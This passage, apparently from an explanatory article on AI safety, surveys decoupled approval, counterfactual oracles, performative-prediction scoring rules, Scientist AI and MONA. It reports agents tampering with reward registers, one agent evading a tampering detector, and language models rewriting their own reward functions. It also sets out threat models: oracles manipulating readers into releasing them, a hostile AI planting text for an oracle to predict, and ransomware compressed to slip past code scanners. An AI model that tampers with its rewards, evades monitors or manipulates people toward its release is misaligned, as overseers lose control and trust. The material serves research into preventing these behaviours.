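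The result concerns the average update. Individual updates still contain the bonus, which makes them noisy, especially when the bonus is large. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update never lowers expected approval for a simple policy that mixes two fixed ones. For a neural network, they show only that the average update is the same as it would be with honest feedback, so training may still get stuck wherever it would with honest feedback.

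The evaluator does not have to recognise tampering, or penalise it as such, for decoupled approval to work. In the Alignment Newsletter, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of an assistant that could rewrite the file where it stores its user's satisfaction ratings. When the assistant submits this action as a query, the evaluator only needs to notice that rewriting a file does not help it be a good assistant, even if they don't realise that it would falsify the ratings.

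### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Q-learning is another standard method of reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of how good each action is in each state, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, with an occasional random choice to explore. In decoupled approval Q-learning (DA-QL), the system again draws the taken action and the query action independently. It then moves the query action's Q-value part of the way towards the score:

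Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) Q(s, k) + α d̃

Uesato and colleagues found in a two-action example that independent draws are not enough here. The evaluator's true approval is 1 for the honest action and 0 for the tampering action, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to whichever score comes next. At any given step, the bonus is equally likely whichever action is queried, so the honest action should keep its lead of 1. In simulation, however, the tampering action had the higher Q-value on almost every step.

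This happened because the policy changes during training. While the tampering action has the higher Q-value, the system mostly takes it and mostly submits it as the query, and it scores around 10. The occasional honest query scores 11, so the honest action's Q-value slowly rises until it is the higher of the two. The system then takes and queries the honest action most of the time. Without the bonus from tampering, honest queries score only 1, and the honest action's Q-value collapses. The tampering action then has the higher Q-value again, because its Q-value still reflects scores that included the bonus. The two draws are independent at each step, but both follow the changing policy, which confounds them and makes them correlated over the whole run.

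An importance-sampling correction removes the problem by dividing the learning rate by the probability of the query. If the system queries the honest action one time in ten and the tampering action nine times in ten, the learning rate for the honest action is nine times as large as the rate for the tampering action. On average, each period of training then has equal weight in both Q-values, so a bonus raises them equally. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction and uniform corruption, the differences between Q-values converge to the differences in true approval, so the action with the highest Q-value is the one the evaluator most approves of. DA-PG needs no such correction, because its corruption term averages zero at each step under any policy.

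Each method ran 100 times on the two-action example, from random starting values. DA-QL favoured the honest action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, but in only 15 without the correction. Q-learning that scored the action taken never reached that level. DA-PG reached it in 95 runs, and its single-draw counterpart in none.

### The adviser whose charm works at once

Suppose an adviser trained with DA-PG gives a charming answer with probability p and a plain one otherwise. It drafts two answers to each question, sends one to the user, and asks the user to score the other. The answer sent charms the user with probability p, whichever kind of draft they are scoring, so the average score is 6 + 5p for a plain draft and 4 + 5p for a charming one. These are the same scores that Arthur, Christiano's approval-directed agent, calculated, but here p is the adviser's actual rate of charming answers,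 so it doesn't have to be estimated.

The plain answer again leads by 2. If a single parameter sets the probability p that the adviser gives the charming answer, the average update to that parameter is proportional to p(1 − p) times the charming answer's lead. That lead is −2 with two draws, so charming answers become rarer, but it is 9 − 6 = 3 with one draw, so they become more common.

Now suppose charm makes the evaluator like charming answers more but doesn't change their opinion of plain ones. A plain draft then always scores 6, while a charming one still averages 4 + 5p. As with Arthur, the charming draft has the higher average score once p exceeds 0.4.

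| Chance that the adviser charms (p) | Boost to every score: plain | Boost to every score: charming | Boost to charming answers only: plain | Boost to charming answers only: charming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

The result now depends on how often the adviser charms when training starts. If it charms in 30% of its answers, it will tend to charm less and less, but at 50% it will tend towards charming every time. Decoupling still helps because it multiplies the boost by the chance that the adviser was being charming anyway, whereas with a single draw, training would favour charm from any starting point. The threshold for the starting rate is the plain answer's honest lead divided by the boost, here 2/5, or 40%. A boost of 20 would lower it to 10%, and a boost of less than 2 would never be enough to favour charm.

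*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) analyses several designs, including decoupled approval, as replacing an action's actual effect on some sensitive part of the world with the effect of a default policy. In decoupled approval, the default is the system's own current policy, sampled a second time. The scores therefore come from an evaluator who has been influenced as much as the system usually influences people, rather than from one it has left alone. The less often the system charms people, the closer the scores are to the evaluator's honest judgment.

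Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing", since taking one raises the observed feedback specifically for queries about that same action. They acknowledge that these actions break their assumption and that the assumption is too strong for many real settings. Human tastes are an obvious case, since a user whom a recommender has won over to conspiracy theories will rate conspiracy theories more highly, but probably not cookery videos. They suspect that their guarantees would hold with high probability if the system were sufficiently unlikely to choose such actions at each step, but they have not proved it. The adviser's figures are consistent with this, though they also show that how rare such actions must be depends on the size of the boost.

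### The REALab experiments

Most simulators cannot show whether an agent would tamper, because they deliver the reward through a channel that the agent's actions cannot reach. Kumar and colleagues, then at DeepMind, built REALab to remove that protection. Agents move around a simulated three-dimensional world, and all their feedback passes through objects in it called registers. The main type of register is a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. Pushing one block changes the next score the agent reads, while pushing the other changes every later score as well.

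In 2020, Uesato and colleagues used REALab to test decoupled approval with neural networks. In their main task, Unlock Door, an agent collects small apples worth 1 point each in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number in the register ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

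All the feedback came from a neural network rather than a person. The researchers had already trained this network on a version of the task with secure rewards, and it scored each queried action by how much better it was than the average action. They did not try to make it penalize tampering. The agent from that secure version also served as the baseline, since moving the blocks could not increase its reward.

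| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning, scoring the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients, scoring the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |
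| Baseline with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline's 6% comes from accidents, since an agent crossing the room sometimes knocks a block. DA-PG agents tampered no more often than that. Agents scored on the action they took tampered three times as often. Videos show them gathering apples as intended until their route brought them to a register, which they threw or carried to raise their score before returning to the task. Training them only on the next score had removed the incentive to go looking for a register, but they still had an incentive to use one within reach.

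The detector was a second neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise tampering. When tested on a standard agent not used in its training, it caught every episode in which the agent tampered. The researchers then penalised a new agent whenever the detector flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode if the signal was strong. The agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the cut-off. Decoupled approval avoids this weakness because it removes the gain from tampering instead of relying on detection.

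Decoupling accounts for only part of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning. Among the Q-learning agents, tampering fell from 78% to 26% with the switch to approval and a one-step horizon, then to 12% with decoupling and its correction. The agents in the first comparison also had different information, since the approval agents learned from an evaluator that already knew how to do the task, while the standard agent had to work it out from the rewards for apples.

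The results are averages over two training runs with different random seeds. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agents, whose rates varied by 20 points across three runs. The drop from 18% to 6% is therefore larger than the variation between runs, though two runs is a small sample. Returns varied by up to a point, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 is not meaningful.

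In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the agents collected some objects and avoided others, and this time the researchers trained the evaluator to recognise and disapprove of tampering. Standard reinforcement learning agents tampered in 68% of episodes. Every approval agent tampered in 3% or fewer, and decoupling the feedback made no measurable difference. Decoupling did make a large difference in a separate test on 1,000 randomly generated decision processes, each with ten states and four actions, in which the corruption was bigger than the rewards. DA-PG earned at least 80% of the evaluator's own return in all of them, and its single-draw counterpart did so in 35%.

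REALab allowed self-aggrandising actions, so it did not fully satisfy the assumption behind the proofs. The low tampering rates are some evidence that the method can tolerate exceptions to that assumption, but they don't show how many it could tolerate with a human evaluator. A person's tastes can shift in more ways than REALab's feedback, which depends on the distance between two blocks.

### What a human evaluator would have to do

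The simulated evaluator could score any action instantly and consistently, and each agent took roughly 100 million steps to train. Uesato and colleagues accept that people could not supply feedback on this scale. They point to earlier approval-based systems that learned Atari Bowling, or simple levels in Minecraft, from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Those systems did not use decoupled queries, which are probably harder to judge because a person has to imagine what the queried action would have led to, rather than watch what happens after the action the system took. In the adviser's case, the person also has to read a draft that may itself persuade them.

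Shah points out in the Alignment Newsletter that many real forms of tampering would be permanent, but REALab puts the blocks back after every episode. An agent there can tamper, gain nothing on average, and gradually stop. If an agent rewrites the source code of its reward function while exploring, the damage is done even if training would not have reinforced the action. Decoupled approval therefore works best when each act of tampering does little harm and only a long series of them would be serious. Shah adds that a system able to reason about its incentives in advance might never tamper if it had nothing to gain, whereas the agents in these experiments had to learn from experience.

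### Language models

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with decoupled approval, but there is evidence that language models can learn to tamper. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, and some went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to do so. The evidence review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in less than 1% of cases and under artificial conditions, but that further training against gaming did not eliminate it. A similar set-up would suit a test of decoupled approval because the tampering and the feedback are both easy to record.

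In the closest experiment, Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, tried a method they call conceptually related to decoupled approval. A language model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, and the application was then accepted or rejected based on the rewritten text. They built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. They passed each rewrite to a frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, and scored the rewrite by the result of the copy's decision. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and the frozen copy's decisions came to depend on it.

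This result is not direct evidence against decoupled approval, because the score was still for the summary the model had actually written and depended on what happened after the frozen copy read it. Decoupled approval would have scored a separately drawn summary on an evaluator's judgment of its merits. Farquhar and colleagues consider decoupled approval similar in spirit to their own method, but say it rests on stronger assumptions and has more conceptual implementations.

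## Counterfactual oracles: rewarding only answers that nobody reads

Decoupled approval takes its scores from people the system may already have influenced. A counterfactual oracle avoids this because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed the design for questions that later events will settle, such as how much profit a company will make.

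### Predictions that make themselves true

An oracle can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. A self-confirming prediction comes true because people believe it. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy when it forecasts a rise and sell when it forecasts a fall, which moves prices as forecast. Either forecast would be accurate, so a reward for accuracy gives the oracle no reason to choose the one that is better for people.

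The reward may even favour a forecast that brings about a worse outcome, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. A forecast that a company will be worthless could drive away its customers and investors, and the value of a bankrupt company is easy to predict. The adviser that charms its evaluator has the same kind of incentive, but here the answer influences its readers, whose actions change the events that determine the score.

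Armstrong and O'Rourke plan for the worst case, in which the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and at least one answer would lead people to release it from confinement, which would bring it the maximum reward. An oracle that is still collecting rewards when people read its answers would give that answer. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer would remove this incentive, but the oracle would then have no reason to give a useful answer either.

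### How erasure works

Their solution is to hide a few answers at random and reward the oracle only for those:

1. People ask about some measurable quantity F, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability, to erase the answer. This is the erasure event, E.
3. If E happens, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer, and gives the oracle a score S(F, o).
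4. If E does not happen, the oracle receives 0 and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

An answer that would talk people into releasing the oracle now earns nothing. If E happens, nobody reads it, and if E does not happen, the reward is fixed at 0. Likewise, if the adviser worked this way and forecast its user's tax bill, charming wording could not raise its score, because nobody would read the answers that are scored.

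Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle. People can read every answer, but the oracle must choose from a short list of answers believed to be safe, such as yes and no. The oracle can still make a prediction come true by announcing it, so it suits questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it.

### Why the best answer is the expected value

The score S has to reward honest forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a score whose average is highest when the forecaster reports the expected value of the quantity. A common one is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². Suppose a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 10. Announcing 7 scores −9 either way. Announcing 4 scores 0 half the time and −36 the other half, which averages −18. In general, the average score is

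E[−(F − o)²] = −Var(F) − (E(F) − o)²

The variance, Var(F), measures how much the outcome varies, and the forecaster cannot change it. The remaining term is greatest when o = E(F).

There are many proper scoring rules. Any smooth curve g that bends upwards everywhere gives one:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

This score is the height at F of the line tangent to the curve at o. Its average is the tangent's height at E(F). The tangent lies below the curve except at o, so the average is highest when o = E(F). If g(o) = o², the score is 2Fo − o², which equals the negative squared error plus F². This score and the negative squared error favour the same answer as long as the answer cannot affect F.

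With erasure, the oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − P(E)) × 0

The probability of erasure, whether 1% or 50%, multiplies every possible answer's expected score by the same amount, so it does not affect which answer is best. When E happens, nobody reads the answer o, so F does not depend on it. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

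### The company-profit experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If the prediction was public, it affected investors and customers, and the profit became

0.7 × (profit without a prediction) + 0.6 × (prediction)

Consider the company that would make 6 without a prediction.

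| Prediction announced | Actual profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

An oracle trained on answers that people read would keep raising its prediction towards the profits it observed, until the two matched at 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learns only from cases where its answer is erased before anyone reads it. The company always makes 6 in those cases, so the oracle predicts 6.

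In the experiment, the network's error on erased answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not. More training cannot remove the remaining error, because the network correctly predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and publishing the answer changes the result. By the formula, each company makes 30% more than the published prediction, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies.

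Whether this matters depends on what people want to know. Someone deciding whether to buy shares after the announcement needs 7.8, while someone who wants to know how the company would do without the announcement needs 6. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) suggests comparing an oracle's predictions with and without the assumption of erasure to estimate how far a prediction could manipulate events. For this company, the prediction would be 6 with that assumption and 10.5 without it.

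### Questions, repeats and scarce data

The automatic system must be able to check the answer without human help, which rules out moral questions, for example. There must also be an outcome to check the answer against, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is erased. How accurately the system scores erased answers limits how good the published answers can be.

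The design also requires that people not ask again after an erasure. If they put the same question about the company to a second copy of the oracle, that copy's answer will probably be public, so it will affect the profit used to score the first answer. If each copy has a 1% chance of erasure and both learn from such cases, their predictions will climb to about 10.4, almost the self-confirming value. Rubi and Johannes expect this to be a problem in practice, because the people running an oracle will want all their answers and may ask again in different words. Answers to related questions can also reveal the hidden answer.

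Training data are scarce because most answers earn no score. At an erasure rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 training cases takes about 100,000 questions. Raising the rate gives more data but fewer usable answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke reduce the shortage somewhat by letting one erasure cover several questions and rewarding the oracle with the sum of its scores on them. Long-range forecasts remain slow to learn from, since a ten-year forecast can't be scored for ten years.

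### The design as supervised learning

The proposal can be understood in terms of supervised learning, an ordinary machine learning method in which a system learns to match its outputs to known correct answers, called labels. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, interprets an erasure as the selection of one case for training. The system keeps learning while in use, a random draw picks the training cases, and the system's outputs must not influence the labels for those cases.

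Under this interpretation, the training program can skip the cases where the answer was published instead of assigning them a reward of 0, and the oracle doesn't need a goal of maximising reward. Armstrong also describes a version that predicts the next item in a sequence of observations, where a special message in the sequence marks an erasure.

Christiano had already considered a version with a human evaluator, which he called counterfactual oversight. The system predicts what a person would have said if consulted, and the person labels a random sample of cases after reading the question but not the system's answer. If the adviser worked this way, its user would occasionally write an answer before seeing the adviser's, and training would reward the adviser for matching it. The adviser could not use its answer to charm the user into a favorable label, though earlier published answers might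 still have changed the user's views.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, as in Christiano's review protocol, an unpredictable draw selects the training cases after the system has answered, so good behaviour on those cases is strong evidence of good behaviour on the rest. Training on old data gives no such assurance, because the world changes and old data may contain misleading patterns.

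The assurance covers which answers the system gives but doesn't guarantee that they will be accurate. In the profit experiment, the network predicts 6 whether or not the answer is erased, as Christiano's argument implies, but the published prediction is still wrong by 1.8.

### When the scorer is insecure

The argument for the design assumes that an oracle can influence its score only by answering well. In the discussion of Dai's post, AI researcher Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, and a sufficiently capable oracle might find a way to interfere with that machine. Even if the machine were hard to hack, people would still be running a system that looks for ways to harm them.

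Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller if the oracle's answer stayed in a computer's memory until a simple program compared it with an independently produced label. Christiano added that gradient descent would not optimise for this kind of hacking. Gradient descent adjusts a system to reduce its error on the current case, so an oracle that had hacked its way to zero error would stop changing.

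The question then becomes what goal the trained system has. Dai pointed out that a system whose goal is to match the label behaves the same as one whose goal is to make the machine register a match, until there is a chance to hack the machine. Even a system with the first goal might try to change the label. The design therefore needs a system that ignores any influence it has over the label, and Dai concluded that training one was harder than he had first thought.

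### Several oracles at once

Even when one oracle's answer is erased, people can still read the answers of other oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. When OpenAI hides its oracle's answer, people can still read DeepMind's, so OpenAI's oracle learns to predict a market that has responded to DeepMind's forecast. DeepMind's oracle likewise learns to predict a market that has responded to OpenAI's forecast. The two oracles adjust to each other until they reach a self-confirming prediction.

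Little protection remains in the profit experiment if two oracles have independent 1% chances of erasure and either one's forecast affects the company's profit when published alone. Their forecasts also settle at about 10.4, by the same calculation as for a repeated question, but here nobody has broken a rule. The two organisations could prevent this by using the same random draw, so that both answers are erased together and the company makes 6. Every organisation with an influential oracle would have to cooperate.

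Another possible solution is to have the oracle predict a world without other oracles. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers this approach for models that predict text or other observations, and concludes that the imagined world should probably contain no powerful AI systems. Other AI systems that try to anticipate the hidden prediction can indirectly bring back its effects. But a world without powerful AI may be too different from the real one for forecasts about it to be useful. It also cannot supply training data, because a random draw cannot remove other AI systems from the real world. Rubi and Johannes suggest imagining that a simpler predictor with fixed answers replaces the oracle. This would keep the imagined world closer to the real one, but somebody would have to choose the replacement.

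### Dangerous systems and correlated copies

An oracle's answer describes a world in which its answer was erased, and something dangerous may happen in that world. Dai worries that a hostile agent, such as an unaligned AI system or an unfriendly government, could gain control of the data that determine the score. Suppose people ask for the text of an important research paper that will appear in ten years. If a hostile AI system takes over before then, it could put a harmful text where the scorer will look. An accurate oracle would predict that text, and people would read it today.

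The danger could extend further into the future if each oracle is asked to predict the next one's answer, because a message could then pass back through the whole chain. People can break the chain by asking no more questions after an erasure until the period covered by the erased forecast has passed. This is practical because erasures are rare, but it doesn't help if the hostile system arises within the range of a single forecast. Short-range forecasts reduce that risk, and numerical answers leave little room for a harmful message. The hostile system would also have to aim to influence a world in which the erasure never happened, since its message would achieve nothing in its own.

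A different objection concerns an oracle that knows there are many copies of it. Suppose it considers an answer that would lead readers to free every oracle. If it gives this answer, then other copies, which reason in the same way, have probably given it too. One of them may already be free and could rescue this oracle before its episode ends. In symbols, the danger arises if

P(another copy is free | this oracle gives the freeing answer) > P(another copy is free)

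The answer is evidence that the other copy has been released, although it does not cause the release. Limiting the oracle's reward to the current episode doesn't remove the problem, because the rescue would come during that episode.

An oracle that considers only what its answer causes would treat the other copies' past choices as fixed, so it would have no reason to give the freeing answer. Rubi and Johannes think the safest oracle would ignore both the effects of its answers and this kind of correlation. They think training is unlikely to produce such an oracle by default, and say nobody knows how to make it more likely. The dangers from hostile systems and correlated copies are theoretical, and the network in the profit experiment was far too simple to test either.

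### Scoring forecasts that people do read

Erasure gives up the use of some answers so that the scoring rewards accuracy rather than influence. Researchers have since asked whether a better scoring rule could achieve this for published forecasts. They call a prediction "performative" if it affects the outcome it predicts. Classical theory excludes such predictions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the exclusion to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which explicitly assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

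Without that assumption, two scores that give the same incentive when nobody reads the answer can give very different incentives, as the company in the profit experiment shows. With the negative squared error, the best public prediction is 10.5, because its error is zero. The score 2Fo − o² is also proper, but the profit is now 4.2 + 0.6o, so the score becomes 8.4o + 0.2o² and rises with every increase in the prediction. Announcing 20 scores 248, even though the company then makes only 16.2, while announcing 10.5 scores 110.25.

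Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this problem is general. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest forecast is the only one that maximizes the expected score when forecasts don't affect events. For every such rule, there are cases in which the only fixed point does not earn the highest score when forecasts do affect events. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it assigns some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

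One of their examples is a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect a run, so the forecast changes the probability of one. Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% match the probability that results from publishing them. Under a standard quadratic score, a forecast of 10% earns 0.82 on average. Announcing that a run is certain makes the actual probability about 95% and earns 0.89. A system that maximised this score would therefore cause a run that the accurate forecast of 10% would probably have avoided.

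For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scoring rules whose best forecasts are as close to fixed points as desired, if the forecast's influence is bounded. They prove that this method cannot make their error bounds arbitrarily small for three or more outcomes. Even a perfect fixed point would not settle whether the system should forecast a safe bank or a failing one. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, which also covers questions with two outcomes, Chan (2022) finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, but that a simple class of rules deters it in a model that includes audits.

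*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses competition between predictors instead. People ask what would happen under each action they might take, then choose one. Once the action is fixed, the forecast no longer affects events, but a predictor can still lie to influence the choice. In one example, action A has a 50% chance of the result people want, and action B has a 25% chance. B's outcome is easier to predict, so under a logarithmic score a lone predictor does better by claiming that A has only a 20% chance and getting people to choose B.

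Hudson proposes scoring each predictor by how much it outperforms the others on the action people choose. No predictor then gains by steering people towards a predictable action, because that helps them all equally. If people also trust the most favourable forecast for each action, a second predictor can report A's true chance of 50%, get A chosen, and beat the predictor that gave a false forecast. Hudson proves that predictors forecast the best action honestly in any equilibrium, where none can gain by changing only its own forecasts. The proof assumes that they all have access to the true probabilities.

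In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, ordinary training made predictors more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, because they learned to influence the choice. Competitive training avoided this and could undo manipulation that a predictor had already learned. Unlike erasure, it trains predictors on answers that people use. Hudson has tested it only in this artificial setting, where he deliberately let predictors learn from their effect on the choice. The simulation is therefore a demanding test of competitive training, but it does not show how often ordinary predictors would learn to manipulate.

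### Scientist AI

Removing the reward for influence may not produce a predictor that ignores its influence. Hudson notes that a system trained only on historical data might still use its influence once deployed, because nothing in its training determined how it should behave when its answers affect outcomes. Developers might also introduce an incentive for influence by keeping whichever versions of a system perform best in use.

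In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI to address this problem. It would learn possible explanations of how the world works, then use them to calculate the probability of any statement. The calculation includes no reward for an answer's effects, and with more computing power, the answers should converge on a single set of probabilities determined by the system's data and initial assumptions.

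*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a requirement called consequence-invariant training. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not reward, adjust or select it according to the effects of its published answers. They can record those effects and include them in the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change does not improve its training score.

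A counterfactual oracle predicts what happens if nobody sees its answer. Scientist AI would instead treat publishing an answer as an event whose effects it can predict. Asked about the company in the profit experiment, it could forecast a profit of 6 with no announcement, 7.8 after an announcement of 6, and 10.5 after an announcement of 10.5. Self-confirming predictions would still occur, but a separate program would decide which forecast to release, using explicit criteria that people can inspect. For the bank, this program could choose the 10% forecast over the 90% one because it leads to less harm.

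Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical test for consequence-invariance. Roughly, if two possible futures are equally likely under the predictor's initial assumptions and differ only by a relabelling, swapping them must not change how training proceeds. In their example, a predictor passes a similar test, and each of its forecasts affects whether a point on a number line next moves left or right. This predictor cannot steer the point to +5 from both sides, because swapping left and right would make −5 the target. It could still steer the point to 0, which the swap leaves in place. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the situation has.

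Their main safety result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far despite a filter on its answers:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The inequality follows from these definitions, so its usefulness depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training would not reward that coordination. But neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

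To suggest how small R could be, they imagine a filter for a mental-health chatbot that would have to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If each miss had a 1% chance and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure depends on independence, which the theorem does not assume, and a single flaw in a neural network could cause many of the misses at once.

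Bengio and colleagues do not report training such a predictor, and they specify the requirements for preparing its data but not a complete method. Their guarantee covers only a single predictor. They leave open whether it would hold for several that interact, and counterfactual oracles can return to making self-confirming predictions when they interact.

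## Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Under myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), the evaluator can score every action, but training adjusts each action only according to its own score. MONA can therefore be used to train advisers and programming assistants, which have to learn from work that people see and judge. A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads, which limits it to questions that later events can settle. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA at Google DeepMind, which aims to keep any long-term planning by AI systems understandable to humans (Google DeepMind, 2025).

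### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA differ in what they count towards the score of an action taken at step i.

| Method | What training tries to maximise, on average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … |
| MONA | Iᵢ + Aᵢ |

The first row is the usual discounted return, starting from the reward at step i. In the second row, Iᵢ is the immediate reward for what the action achieves at that step. Aᵢ is the approval reward, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. MONA has no term for the rewards actually received at later steps.

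Approval could teach the thermostat to heat a cold room, which myopic training alone would never do. An evaluator who knows that heaters warm rooms could give an approval reward of 1 for switching the heater on and 0 for leaving it off. Training on one step at a time is then enough for the thermostat to learn to switch the heater on.

Both methods can therefore produce far-sighted behaviour, but in MONA the foresight comes from the evaluator. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover any sequence of actions that leads to high rewards, including sequences that nobody understands. MONA rewards an early step for its later benefits only if the evaluator expects those benefits, and the evaluator has to judge the step without seeing how it turns out.

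For neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues implement MONA with a small change to ordinary training:

1. The agent works through a whole episode as usual.
2. The training program cuts the record of the episode into separate one-step episodes.
3. It adds the approval reward to each step's reward, unless the reward already includes it.
4. It runs a standard policy-gradient update on the one-step episodes.

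The agent still encounters the situations that its earlier actions created, but the earlier actions get no credit for them. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that could affect what it does next. A step might be one reply for a chatbot, or one request to a site for an agent that uses the web.

The method targets hacks that the evaluator would not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money with a computer and discovers that it can email ransomware. Its developers did not foresee this, but they scan all outgoing code and penalise anything malicious. Ordinary reinforcement learning could teach the agent to compress the code first, because the emails would then escape the penalty. Under MONA, the only reward for compressing the code is the evaluator's approval, and an evaluator who has never thought about scanners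 has no reason to prefer compressed code. This argument works if compressing and sending are separate steps. If a single action did both, avoiding the penalty would raise that action's own score.

### Which incentives disappear

Farquhar and colleagues state the result formally as Theorem 3.1. In their diagram, the action aᵢ leads to a state sᵢ, which determines the rewards for that step and leads on to the next state, sᵢ₊₁. When the agent takes aᵢ:

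- under ordinary reinforcement learning, it has a control incentive over sᵢ, rᵢ, and every later state and reward;
- under MONA, it has a control incentive over sᵢ, Iᵢ and Aᵢ, but not over any later state or reward.

The proof applies the path test for control incentives. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from the action to the reward at any later step j:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

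Under MONA, the only paths that end in a reward for aᵢ are aᵢ → sᵢ → Iᵢ and aᵢ → sᵢ → Aᵢ. The action still affects later states and scores, but those scores do not count for aᵢ, and no arrow leads from them to a score that does. The agent therefore gains nothing at step i by controlling them.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of the objective, provided that approval does not depend on what happens later. If the evaluator waited to see the outcome, an arrow would run from later states into Aᵢ and restore the incentive. A trained agent could also carry out a multi-step hack by accident if each step scored well by itself.

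MONA does not remove the incentive to mislead the evaluator about the current action. The agent still gains by controlling some variables, including Aᵢ, and it can raise Aᵢ by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well when it will not. Having the agent explain each action before the evaluator scores it could improve the evaluator's forecast, but Farquhar and colleagues note that it can also make single-step hacking more likely.

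### The adviser under MONA

If the adviser's charm affects only later scores, the plain first answer scores higher under MONA, 6 to 4. The adviser then earns a lower total than it would under ordinary training, but its answers are better by the evaluator's original standards.

If charm influences the evaluator while they are still reading, the charming answer beats the plain one 9 to 6. The evaluator's altered state is then part of sᵢ, and the theorem does not rule out influence on sᵢ. Decoupled approval would still favour the plain answer if charm raised every score equally.

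With MONA, the adviser can still learn to take steps that help later in a conversation. For example, a clarifying question might earn an immediate reward of 0 because it doesn't answer anything. If the evaluator expects the question to make the next answer much better, they could give it an approval reward of 7, which is more than the 6 a plain answer would earn. The adviser learns to ask the question because the evaluator can see its purpose. It gets no similar credit for charm that raises later rewards, unless the evaluator approves of being charmed.

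### Tests that the model writes for itself

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, on two-step tasks. In these tasks, both methods received the same scores and differed only in whether the first step got credit for the second step's score. They emphasise that MONA therefore had no extra information and did not need to detect reward hacking.

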